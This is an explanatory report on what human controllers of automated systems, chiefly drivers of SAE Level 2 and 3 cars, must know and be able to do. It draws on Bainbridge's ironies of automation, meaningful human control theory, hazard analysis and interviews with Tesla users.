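# Knowledge and Capacity Requirements for Human Controllers of Automated Systems

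## Why a controller's knowledge and capacities matter

Cars that steer themselves, aircraft autopilots, drones and many industrial plants run for long stretches without anyone touching the controls. People still supervise them, take over when they fail, and answer for the harm they do. Knowledge and capacity requirements state what those people must understand and be able to do. They are meant to keep the system safe and to ensure that anyone blamed for an accident had a real chance of preventing it.

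Suppose a woman is in the driver's seat of a car on a motorway, and the car automatically keeps its lane and its distance from the traffic ahead. She is awake and sober, and the law treats her as the driver. The car's maker built the function to follow moving traffic, and at this speed it does not respond to a stationary lorry, but she believes the car will brake for anything in its path. When she looks up from the radio and sees a lorry broken down in her lane, she has about two seconds to react, and she spends the first waiting for the car to slow down.

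The driver did not know the system's limit, and she saw her mistake too late to act on it. These are separate problems. Had she known the limit, she would probably have kept her eyes on the road. But a driver who knew the limit and had only the same two seconds to act might well have hit the lorry too.

### Controller, knowledge, capacity

The driver is one kind of controller, meaning anyone with a role in directing, supervising or intervening in an automated system, whether on board, at a remote desk or at the design stage. The definition is this wide because the engineer who decided how early the car would sound a warning also shaped what happened on that motorway.

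A knowledge requirement covers what a controller must understand about the system, its limits and the controller's own duties. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) divides this knowledge into know-that and know-how. A person can easily have one without the other. Know-that is theoretical knowledge of how the system works, such as knowing that heavy rain can hide lane markings from the cameras. Know-how is practical skill, such as taking the wheel back at speed without overcorrecting.

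A capacity requirement covers the attention, skill, time, physical means and authority that a controller must have in order to act. The Delft group's test is whether controllers are cognitively, physically and morally capable of doing their assigned tasks. Cognitively, they must be able to notice a problem and identify it. Physically, they must have a brake, for example, and be able to reach it. Morally, they must understand that they will have to answer for the outcome. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) also counts tools and time as part of a person's ability. A car that alerts its driver only at the last second reduces what even a skilled driver can do. Know-how is partly knowledge and partly capacity. How it is classified matters little, as long as nobody treats passing a theory test as proof of it.

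### The SAE levels

How much a driver must know and do depends on how much the car does. The engineering body SAE International first issued the usual scale of driving automation in 2014. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) names six levels. The duties and examples below follow SAE's public chart, as reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), PAVE's handout for the general public.

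| Level | Name | What the person in the driver's seat must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive; the features only warn or help for a moment | Blind spot warning |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive and supervise constantly, with help in steering or in speed | Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Drive and supervise constantly, with help in both | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
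| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drive when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing while the feature is on | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, on any road and in any conditions | A driverless taxi that can go everywhere |

The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is always driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, but from Level 3 on, they are not driving while the automated feature is on. Features at Levels 3 and 4 work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they were designed for. At Level 3, the car can issue a take-over request, a signal to resume driving, so the person must stay fit to respond. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a critical gap, centred on Level 3, between the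 skills drivers have and the skills they need.

Anyone writing requirements should note that the standard assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later in town. Official explanations blur this distinction. Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars*, for example, refers to "Level 2 vehicles" and lists emergency braking as one of their features, then lists it again under Level 0. SAE International excludes emergency braking from its definition of driving automation because it acts only for a moment. A driver who has learned that she owns "a Level 2 car" is prone to mode confusion, which means acting as though the system were in a different state from the one it is in.

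SAE International also defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The level of automation therefore specifies who should be watching, but it is not evidence that anyone can.

### Safety

These requirements are meant to improve safety. A controller who understands the system correctly relies on it where it works and stops relying on it where it does not. She knows its limits, so she is watching when it approaches them. Knowing how it normally behaves also helps her notice a departure sooner, which gives her more time to act, and knowing the likely cause helps her choose the right response.

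Errors at the first link carry through to the rest. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a driver who believes the car is in control while the car's software operates as if the driver were. Too little trust also does harm. A 1980 experiment found that people performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

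That experiment comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks that remains the classic account of how the chain breaks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that the designer sees the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him, but leaves him all the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, and she argued that both are harder than they look.

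An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so experts who have spent a long time only monitoring may perform like beginners when they take over. They will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading means that the plant is faulty or that they misjudged their last action. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than average.

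An operator's knowledge of a process also depends on practice in controlling it. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they come to understand how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. Bainbridge expected operators who had only classroom teaching to understand little of what they were taught and remember less. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

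A controller also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has not been controlling the process and must act immediately has only minimal information to act on.

Monitoring is the task operators are least able to do well. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. And if engineers installed the computer because it can process more factors faster than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems,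 which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's paper relies more on argument than measurement, and it concerns industrial operators, who have supervisors, shifts and simulators. Applying it to motorists is an inference, but one more likely to understate the problem than overstate it, because drivers have less time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she advised providing a reliable automatic response at whatever cost, and not building the process at all if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The broken-down lorry falls under that rule, and training cannot give the driver more time to respond.

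### Responsibility

A system can be safe and still leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the rare accident, so the second aim needs its own argument. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary conditions for holding a person responsible: she must know the particular facts surrounding her action, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. If she could not have known what she was doing or could not have done otherwise, she would be blamed only for occupying the controller's position.

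Matthias then shows how people have applied these conditions to machines. The operating manual transfers control from manufacturer to operator because it specifies how the device will behave, which lets the operator predict it. Common knowledge can serve as the manual. Society holds a person responsible if he uses a candle properly and burns down his house, but it holds the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes, since no user expects that. An operator with less control also bears less blame. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. In this example, nobody is at fault if the vehicle falls into a hole, and everybody shares the cost.

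Matthias was worried about machines that learn. If the Mars vehicle's software uses experience to adjust how it assesses terrain, neither the operator nor the programmer can predict what the vehicle will do at the next hole. Nobody then has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them, which he called the responsibility gap. Later writers distinguish several kinds of gap, and some deny that there is one. The point about manuals matters more for an ordinary driver. If control passes to the operator through the manual, very little passes when nobody reads the manual or could follow it, regardless of the terms of the purchase contract.

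### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

The debate on autonomous weapons brought the two aims together. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that international law should oblige states to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, records in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase came into use without the reference to individual attacks. Different people took it to mean control over whole weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over each attack.

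According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, the scholars Horowitz and Scharre examined the early statements on meaningful human control and concluded that informed action is central to it. The person needs enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (2018) applies this to driving in three requirements: operators make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the lawfulness and context of an action, and have proper training.

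Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the fullest theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control, because that person may simply press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Even someone with real causal influence may lack the psychological capacity to respond properly, or misjudge what the system can do. They add that some legal liability requires only simple causal control, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and courts will struggle to enforce blame without these grounds.

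In their positive account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind their decision responds to reasons and is truly their own. They treat the automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation, however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effect. The system must also register the facts that bear on those reasons. One example of failure is an image classifier that separates wolves from huskies without a mistake until someone shows it a husky in snow, which it gets wrong because it has been tracking the snow.

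The tracing condition is that one can trace the system's actions to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. That person must meet two tests:

(a) they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;

One requirement for human controllers is that they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of the system's effects and the role they occupy.

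Tracking is a demand on the behaviour of the system, and the reasons in question may be those of a legislator or a designer. A car could in principle satisfy it with its passenger asleep. Tracing is the condition that makes demands on a person, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues accordingly derive from it the cognitive, physical and moral capability described above. (They also describe a way to score it.)

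The same person has to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Between them, the two groups have all the necessary understanding, but there is still a gap because no one person has all of it.

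Neither condition guarantees good conduct. A commander who uses a weapon because she knows it cannot comply with the laws of war has it under meaningful human control and is fully responsible for any atrocity that results. Anyone who also wants safety must require it separately.

The wording leaves open two points that are important for drivers. First, the "at least one" person need not be the driver, so tracing alone does not show that motorists need qualifications. That conclusion also requires the premise that the motorist is the one who has to intervene or who will be blamed. Second, "in a position to understand" is weaker than "understands". The woman on the motorway may never have opened a manual that stated the limit plainly. On one reading, she still passes test (a), even though she caused the crash.

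Tracing takes its name from an older idea about responsibility. A drunk driver may be incapable of control when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. In the same way, a controller may be responsible for being helpless later if she could have checked beforehand whether the system would let her do her duty, but did not. Van den Hoven's example is a pilot whose collision-avoidance system locks him into a situation he should have looked into before take-off. But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he was helpless through no fault of his own, the responsibility traces back to them. On this view, designers owe users a system whose limits users can check. The motorway driver therefore probably does not bear most of the fault if her manual mentioned the system's limit only on page 300.

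### Two ways to meet a requirement

When a task demands more than a person can give, one remedy is to teach and license people, keep them in practice, and turn away those who cannot do the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for new systems of training and licensing on these grounds. Another is to fit the system to its users. Bainbridge wanted automatic controls that fail obviously rather than mask a fault until it is out of hand, and automatic shut-down wherever stopping is simple and cheap. The surroundings can also be changed. For example, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane that keeps them out.

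Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a rule from earlier work on human–machine systems that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability. When this rule is broken, training raises the person's ability, as do earlier warnings, which give them more time. Redesigning the system so that the person no longer does the task lowers their responsibility.

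Training and design each have limits. Even a motivated person can watch a quiet display effectively for only about half an hour, so a job that depends on longer watching needs a different design. But designers cannot foresee every fault, and Bainbridge's answer to unknown faults was training, through practice in general problem-solving. In the Delft project, a focus group of eleven Dutch driving examiners urged that monitoring should not be a key task for drivers or part of their training, because it takes extensive instruction and personal qualities that not everybody has. Santoni de Sio and colleagues still concluded that people need training to work with their increasingly automated cars. The examiners seem right about prolonged monitoring, at least for a product sold to anyone with a licence. Training is better focused on what an ordinary driver can learn and remember: where the system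 stops working, how to tell which mode it is in, and how to take back control.

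## Deciding who the controller is and what the task demands

The first step in setting a requirement is to list everyone who influences the system and write down what each person must notice, decide and do, and by when. Besides the driver, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, include the occupants, the designers of the driving system, control-centre staff and governments. Their account of the Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, shows why the others matter. Faulty sensors fed a new automatic control system, and the pilots did not understand that system or know it was on board. Pilots could not be given the task of responding to the system until an engineer or manager had told them about it.

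Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. A motorist has mostly direct control, while an engineer has indirect control through design and testing. They also describe a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which helps to measure how much a machine depends on people. The loop can also be used to break a person's task into steps. Orienting, or making sense of what one has seen, is easy to leave out. The driver in the opening example lost a second at this step because she expected the car to brake.

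Here is a possible first draft of the list for a company that builds and runs automated cars. In it, "notice" includes understanding what one has noticed.

| Role | Notice | Decide | Do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver (Levels 0 to 2) | Hazards, and whether the car is responding to them | Whether to let the car continue | Steer, brake | Within seconds, often less |
| Standby driver (Level 3) | A take-over request or an obvious fault in the car | How to resume safely | Take the controls | Within the time the car allows |
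| Test driver | A prototype behaving differently from the test plan | Whether to let it continue | Take over and report | Before the error becomes dangerous |
| Remote assistant | What has stopped or confused the vehicle | What advice to give | Send information or advice | Before the waiting vehicle becomes a hazard |
| Remote driver | The road, and any delay in the video link | Path and speed | Steer, brake, accelerate | Within seconds, minus the delay |
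| Fleet supervisor | Bad weather, repeated faults, overloaded staff | Whether to withdraw vehicles | Suspend service, send help | Within minutes |
| Engineer | What the system cannot handle and how users misread it | Limits, warnings, handover time | Design, test, document | Before release, and after each incident |
| Manager | Incident reports, gaps in staffing and training | Whether to launch, pause or spend more | Use the authority to do so | Before launch, and within days of a warning |

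Each entry applies to a role rather than a person because one person may hold several roles. A motorist can be both driver and standby driver on one trip. A remote assistant who begins to steer becomes a remote driver, and different rules may then apply.

### Sorting the demands

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving tasks into three levels, which differ in how far ahead the driver has to think. Strategic tasks concern the whole trip, such as choosing a route or deciding whether to set off in fog, and the driver usually has minutes or hours for them. Tactical tasks are manoeuvres such as overtaking or joining a motorway, which take seconds. Operational tasks are the constant small corrections of steering and speed. Lane centring with adaptive cruise control takes over much of the operational work and leaves the rest to the driver. A Level 3 motorway system that changes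 lanes by itself takes over tactical work too.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen looked instead at how a person carries out a task. His 1983 classification has three types of behaviour:

- Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention. An experienced driver keeps the car in its lane this way while talking to a passenger.
- Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure, such as giving way at a junction.
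- Knowledge-based behaviour is what people fall back on when a situation is unfamiliar. They have to work out a goal, plan an action and check whether it is working. A driver who meets two contradictory sets of lane markings at roadworks is in this position.

The term "knowledge-based behaviour" is unfortunate, because a knowledge requirement covers much more than behaviour of that kind. A driver also needs to know the rules of the road, and knowing a rule well saves her from having to reason from scratch.

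Michon's levels and Rasmussen's types are separate classifications, so tasks at the same level can involve different types of behaviour. Steering, for example, is an operational task and normally skill-based, but a novice in her first skid has to think about which way to turn the wheel. Whoever sets a requirement needs both classifications, because Michon's levels indicate how much time a task allows and Rasmussen's types indicate how quickly a particular person is likely to manage it. Probably nobody can perform a task that requires knowledge-based behaviour within one second.

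### Counting what each SAE level demands

*Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) relates Rasmussen's types of behaviour to the SAE levels of automation and counts the behaviours that each level demands of a driver. Its baseline is someone who has just passed a European driving test and so meets the minimum standard for driving an ordinary car.

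The baseline has 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 knowledge-based behaviours. The skills, which range from checking the oil to merging into traffic, come from a 2006 document on harmonising driving tests, written by a working group of CIECA, the international body for driver testing. The rules come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty of 1968. The researchers took the four chapters relevant to drivers and split their 151 main rules into 254. They found no existing list of knowledge-based behaviours, so they compiled one from what advanced driving courses in Europe teach, such as recovering from a skid or interpreting what other drivers are about to do.

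| Type of behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 127 to 114 | 114 | 114 to 43 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 255 to 250 | 250 | 250 to 69 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65 to 81 | 81 | 81 to 34 |

For Levels 1 and 2, the researchers identified which behaviours each of eight assistance systems then on sale would take over. Adaptive cruise control, for example, takes over smooth braking behind another car and the rules on speed limits and following distance. The number of rules can rise slightly at Level 1 because the researchers counted SAE's definitions as rules for the driver to follow.

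A Level 2 driver needs 14 fewer skills and 4 fewer rules than the driver of a manual car, but 16 more knowledge-based behaviours, for a total of 445 instead of 447. Adding up such different things is crude, but the result fits the view in the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) that drivers with assistance features generally have responsibilities similar to those of drivers without them.

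The ranges at Level 3 are wide because they depend on the operational design domain. If the system works only in motorway traffic jams, the driver may still need everything a Level 2 driver needs. If it worked almost everywhere, the remaining skills would mostly be checks of things like the tyres and lights before setting off. Most of the 69 remaining rules would concern matters like registration and loading, and three would apply only after an accident. The 34 remaining knowledge-based behaviours would concern the car itself and the driver's understanding of her own behaviour.

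These low figures are easy to misread. They describe what the driver needs while the system is driving. A Level 3 driver must also resume driving on request, and then she needs everything that a manual driver needs. So the skill requirement at Level 3 is all 128 skills, plus whatever the handover itself demands. Heikoop and colleagues consider it misplaced to expect this of people whose skills have faded through disuse. (They also gave figures for Levels 4 and 5, but describe them as largely speculation.)

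### Why the routine work goes first

Engineers can automate routine work, such as keeping a set distance and staying in lane, because they can specify it. Most drivers already do these things well. The driver is still responsible for everything else, as Bainbridge's operators were, and the system also creates unfamiliar situations that manual drivers don't face. She has to understand which tasks the car is currently doing, coordinate her actions with it, and judge when she can safely do something else.

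Tasks also change type when people lose skills they do not use. Merging by hand may become knowledge-based for someone who has not done it for a year. Heikoop and colleagues note this effect at Level 3 but do not quantify it, so their figure of 34 is probably too low.

They suggest that carmakers automate in the opposite order, starting with tasks people do badly, such as parallel parking and reversing. They admit that tasks people find hard also tend to be hard to program. Parking is at least a partial exception, since some of the cars they considered could already park themselves.

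### How far to trust the count

The count gives every behaviour the same weight. Dimming the dashboard at night and recovering from a skid each count as one knowledge-based behaviour. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours matter more than others and recommend weighting them in future work. Without weights, the fall from 128 skills to 114 is poor evidence that the job has become easier or safer.

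The knowledge-based list is also partly a catch-all for whatever the advanced courses taught that was missing from the other two lists. It includes resting every two hours on a night drive, which looks more like a rule. It also includes several steering techniques whose cited source is a thread on a motoring forum. The Level 1 figure of 127 skills apparently comes from a car with automatic emergency braking, which SAE International does not count as driving automation.

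A more serious weakness is that the count includes no new skills at any level. The researchers added none because basic driving courses did not yet cover assistance systems, but a syllabus that omits automation cannot show which skills automation requires. One such skill is taking over a car that is already moving at 110 km/h in traffic, which nobody learns in a manually driven car.

By 2019, almost no studies had examined how automation changes the full range of driving skills and rules, so the figures for automated driving are largely inferred, and the researchers did not test them on actual drivers. Level 3 cars at the time could manage little beyond traffic jams. The direction of the Level 2 result is still believable because it agrees with Bainbridge's argument and with how the systems work, since they leave the driver with less routine control and more supervision. The exact numbers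 are too uncertain to put into a regulation.

### Deriving demands from hazards

Another way to build a task list is to start from the accidents one wants to prevent. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, does this by treating accidents as problems of control, which can arise even when no part has failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that each controller in such an analysis has a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's picture of what the system is doing, and the control algorithm is how the controller chooses an action. For a human controller, the process model corresponds closely to the knowledge requirement. A driver who wrongly believes that her car brakes for stationary lorries will make wrong decisions, however skilled she is.

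*Road Infrastructure Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems* (Reddy, 2019) sets out the steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of the controllers and how they interact, lists the actions each controller can take, and asks how each action could be unsafe. The analyst then looks for the causes and turns them into requirements. The role list fits well at the diagram stage, which is when analysts assign responsibilities in *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024), an adaptation of STPA to psychological harm from automated vehicles.

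*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways an action can be unsafe. A controller can act in the wrong context, fail to act when action is necessary, act too early or too late, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. A driver, for example, could brake halfway through an automated lane change, fail to brake for a lorry, brake too late for it, or release the pedal too soon.

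NHTSA (2018), the US road safety regulator, used STPA and two other methods to analyse automatic lane centring, and derived five safety goals for the vehicle. The study followed ISO 26262, a standard that deals with malfunctions, but the car in the opening example was not malfunctioning when it failed to brake for the lorry. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) covers cases like this, where the system works as designed but reaches a limit, or its driver misuses it in a foreseeable way.

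Researchers analysed a generic Level 3 motorway system with two controllers, the driver and the system's control module. The driver could switch the system on or off, steer, and use the accelerator or brake. They examined each action with the system on, off or handing over, and compared lane keeping with lane changing. They found, for example, that a driver who brakes during an automated lane change could leave the car stuck between lanes or move it into an occupied space. Braking when startled is usually sensible in a manual car, so training for a driving licence may teach the wrong reflex for an automated lane change.

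Becker and colleagues identified 22 ways the driver or the interface could trigger a hazard. Ten concern the driver, who may mistake another system's warning for this one's, try to switch the system on where it cannot work, or be asleep when the handover ends. The other twelve concern the interface. For example, the designer may have put the controls in a sub-menu, or a passenger may hide them by switching the screen to music. Someone working from a driving syllabus would find hardly any of these problems, and the engineer is responsible for fixing those in the interface.

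Hazard analysis produces requirements only for the controllers in its diagram. Reddy excluded the human driver and ran road tests over about 600 km in the Dutch province of North Holland. The resulting requirements for roads include adequate transitions between curves and strong contrast only at the lane markings. These are useful to the road authority, which arguably belongs on the role list, but they don't cover what a driver must learn. Becker and colleagues included the driver but no remote staff or managers. They also left many thresholds open, including the length of the handover, because these depend on the car.

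Unlike the count of behaviours, though, a hazard analysis can lead to an estimate of risk. Becker and colleagues suggest this condition for a Level 3 system:

F ≥ P1 × [P2 × P3 + (1 − P2) × P4]

F is the highest acceptable risk. P1 is the probability of a situation in which the driver must take over, and P2 is the probability that the system fails to recognise the problem and gives no alert. P3 is the probability that a driver who gets no alert fails to prevent the harm, and P4 is the same probability for a driver who gets one.

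Suppose, with invented numbers, that P2 is 0.1, P3 is 0.8 and P4 is 0.05. The bracket comes to 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125. Almost two-thirds of the failures come from the tenth of cases in which the driver gets no alert, and practice in responding to alerts would not prevent those failures. The formula is a better guide to priorities than the length of a list, although Becker and colleagues warn that data for all four probabilities are not readily available and that the formula assumes they are independent.

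### A task list for a Level 3 motorway driver

The list below applies these methods to the driver of the system that Becker and colleagues describe. The system works at up to about 130 km/h on divided motorways with clear lane markings. It does not handle junctions and may not cope with toll plazas, tunnels, roadworks or extreme weather. The last column compares each demand with the European baseline of Heikoop and colleagues.

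| Moment | Notice and decide | Do | By when | Does an ordinary licence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | What the system can do, what its warnings mean, how a handover works | Complete training in the car | Before using it on the road | **No** |
| Before setting off | Whether car and driver are fit for the trip | Check tyres and lights; be rested and sober | Before departure | Yes |
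| Before setting off | Whether a trailer, load or dirt is blocking a sensor | Clear it, or drive manually | Before switching on | **No** |
| Switching on | Whether road and weather are within the limits | Press the control and check that the system is on | Before looking away from the road | **No** |
| While the system drives | Whether she can still respond | Stay awake and in the seat; avoid knocking the wheel or pedals | Throughout | **Partly**: fitness to drive, but not avoiding accidental switch-off |
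| Nearing a known limit, such as her exit | That the system will hand back control | Put other activities away | Before the request | **No** |
| Obvious fault in the car, such as a burst tyre | That she must act even without a request | Take over | At once | **Partly**: handling the car, but not starting from another activity |
| Take-over request | Which system is signalling, and what the traffic is doing | Take the controls and check that the system has handed over | Within the handover time, which one estimate puts at 10 to 15 seconds | **No** |
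| After the handover | What made the system stop | Drive manually | At once | Yes, if her skills have not faded |
| After a crash | Whether anyone needs help | Stop and follow the accident rules | At once | Yes |

The licence does not cover five of the ten lines and only partly covers two more. Most of the missing demands involve knowing what the system is doing or about to do. At first they call for knowledge-based behaviour, because the driver has no routine for them. Training can turn some of them into rules, such as "put the phone away two kilometres before the exit", which are much easier to apply under pressure than a general understanding of the system's limits.

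The driver's list of demands deliberately leaves out watching for errors that the system does not announce. Becker and colleagues point out that a disengaged driver may be slow to recognise such an error, and the formula shows how much this could matter. But it would be unfair to hold a Level 3 driver to this task, since the design relieves her of monitoring the road. The engineer's list should instead include a demand to make silent errors rare.

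Other responsibilities can also shift between driver and system. Becker and colleagues give the example of reversible lanes, where the direction of traffic changes and the system should run only behind an adequate barrier. They make the system responsible for recognising these lanes because a driver may not know what counts as adequate. If the system cannot be switched on where it does not work, the driver no longer has to judge the road and the weather. She only has to notice whether the system is on, which a salesperson could teach her before she drives the car away.

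## Specifying what the controller must know about the system

An ordinary driving licence covers little of what a Level 3 driver must know about her car. A rule requiring "adequate knowledge" of the car would not help much, because neither she nor an examiner could tell when she had enough.

*Human Factors Guidelines Report 5* (Souman, van Weperen and colleagues, 2021), written for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, addresses the similar problem of making design guidelines testable when they are full of words like "timely" and "sufficient". It proposes defining each term, choosing something to measure, and setting a value that separates a pass from a fail. One guideline asks for timely and effective communication when an assistance system changes state. For lane centring, this becomes a rule that the driver must get a signal within 0.5 seconds of the system losing the lane markings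 and going from active to standby. The half second is only an illustration, and at 110 km/h the car covers about 15 metres in that time. The report leaves "effectively" undefined because it is even harder to make specific. A designer can choose a brightness and text size that make a message visible, but the driver may still not understand it.

The table below applies the same steps to what a driver must know about a Level 2 car. Most of the example answers come from *Assisted Steer*, a page of Tesla's Model Y owner's manual for China. The one about blocked lanes comes from the Autosteer page of Tesla's Model S manual. The checks are suggestions.

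| Question | Example answer | How to check that she knows it | When she can learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | It steers within the lane and keeps to a set speed | She lists the tasks it leaves to her | Before driving |
| Where does it work? | On roads with lane markings that the cameras can see | She sorts photographs of roads into suitable and unsuitable | Before driving |
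| How does it fail? | It may not stop for an object blocking the lane | In a simulator, she brakes for a stationary lorry without waiting for the car | Before driving |
| What do its signals mean? | A chime confirms that assisted steering is on | She hears each sound and explains it | Before driving |
| Which mode is it in now? | A grey icon means that assisted steering is available but not active | She glances at the display and says who is steering | **Only while driving, from the display** |
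| Who is responsible in this mode? | The driver, throughout | She says who must watch the road | Before driving, for each mode |
| How does she take over? | The brake pedal or the right scroll button cancels assisted steering | She cancels it without looking down | Before driving, with practice |

Some of the checks require the driver to act, because a person who can state a system's limit may still wait for the car to brake. It also matters who is tested. Souman and colleagues point out that experts judge systems more consistently than ordinary users but also know more about how the systems work. To find out whether a chime makes sense, a carmaker should test it on people who have just bought the car.

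Souman and colleagues also concede that it is unclear when a driver knows enough about a complex system. An average score would be a poor pass mark, because the driver in the opening example might have answered six of the seven questions correctly.

### Mental models and how they go wrong

A mental model is a person's working understanding of a system, which she uses to predict what it will do next. In an emergency, she has no time to go through a list of the system's limitations. She acts on what she expects the system to do, so the list helps only if it has already changed her expectations.

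A driver who overestimates what the system can do relies on it where it does not work. Experience can strengthen the mistake. If the system does not brake for stationary lorries, for example, she may follow moving traffic for a year without meeting one, and each uneventful trip seems to confirm that the car brakes for everything.

A driver who expects too little of a safety feature gives up protection. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,584 UK car owners in January 2025 and found that 30% of drivers turned off blind-spot monitoring at least some of the time. The survey measured disuse, though, and some of these drivers may understand the feature but find its warnings irritating.

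A driver can have an accurate model of every mode and still be wrong about which one is active, an error known as mode confusion. She may press the control and assume that the function has come on, or knock the wheel and switch it off without noticing. The system can also change mode by itself, as when lane centring goes to standby because the markings have faded. If she misses the change, neither she nor the system is steering. It is usually less dangerous for her to think the function is off when it is on, in which case she might try to steer around a pothole and feel the wheel resist. In a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 functions, a driver who confuses the two is also wrong about whether she has to watch the road.

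### Knowing the limits and knowing the present state

A driver can learn from a course or manual that heavy rain may hide lane markings from the cameras, but only the interface can show her that the cameras lost the markings two seconds ago. She needs both kinds of knowledge to use either one well. The display does not help her if she has never learned what the grey icon means, and if she knows about rain but gets no signal, she has to guess whether the car is still steering.

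The fifth question in the table is mainly a requirement on the carmaker. Tesla's manual for China describes a chime and a brief message when assisted steering comes on. A driver talking to a passenger may miss both, so the display also needs to keep showing the mode.

Even a perfect mode display can show only what the system has detected. In the opening example, the display would have correctly shown that the function was on, but the driver needed to know beforehand that the function would not brake for a stationary lorry.

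Reminding drivers of a limit just before it matters is one way to connect the two kinds of knowledge. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), a study of real-world videos, found over-reliance among drivers. It recommends telling drivers what the system can and cannot do in various scenarios, and alerting them when the car enters a route or zone where those scenarios apply. The recommendation is sensible, but the study did not test it. The videos also did not record the state of the drivers, and people may prefer to upload clips in which the car is at fault.

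### What Tesla users know

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, leaving out the four in German. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Both products are Level 2 systems, but the Beta, an early-access version, also made turns at junctions.

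Tesla holds the driver responsible, so the researchers treated the driver as the person who must satisfy the tracing condition. Based on Tesla's instructions, they required the driver to know to stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel, to be able to correct the car, and to accept responsibility for it.

Thirty-nine participants described driving with both hands on the wheel, and 13 described driving with one hand. One participant rested both hands underneath the wheel on the motorway and jiggled it whenever a prompt appeared. Nineteen explicitly agreed that they had to stay in control and remain responsible, including one who expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. These figures count the participants who raised each theme, so they do not measure compliance rates.

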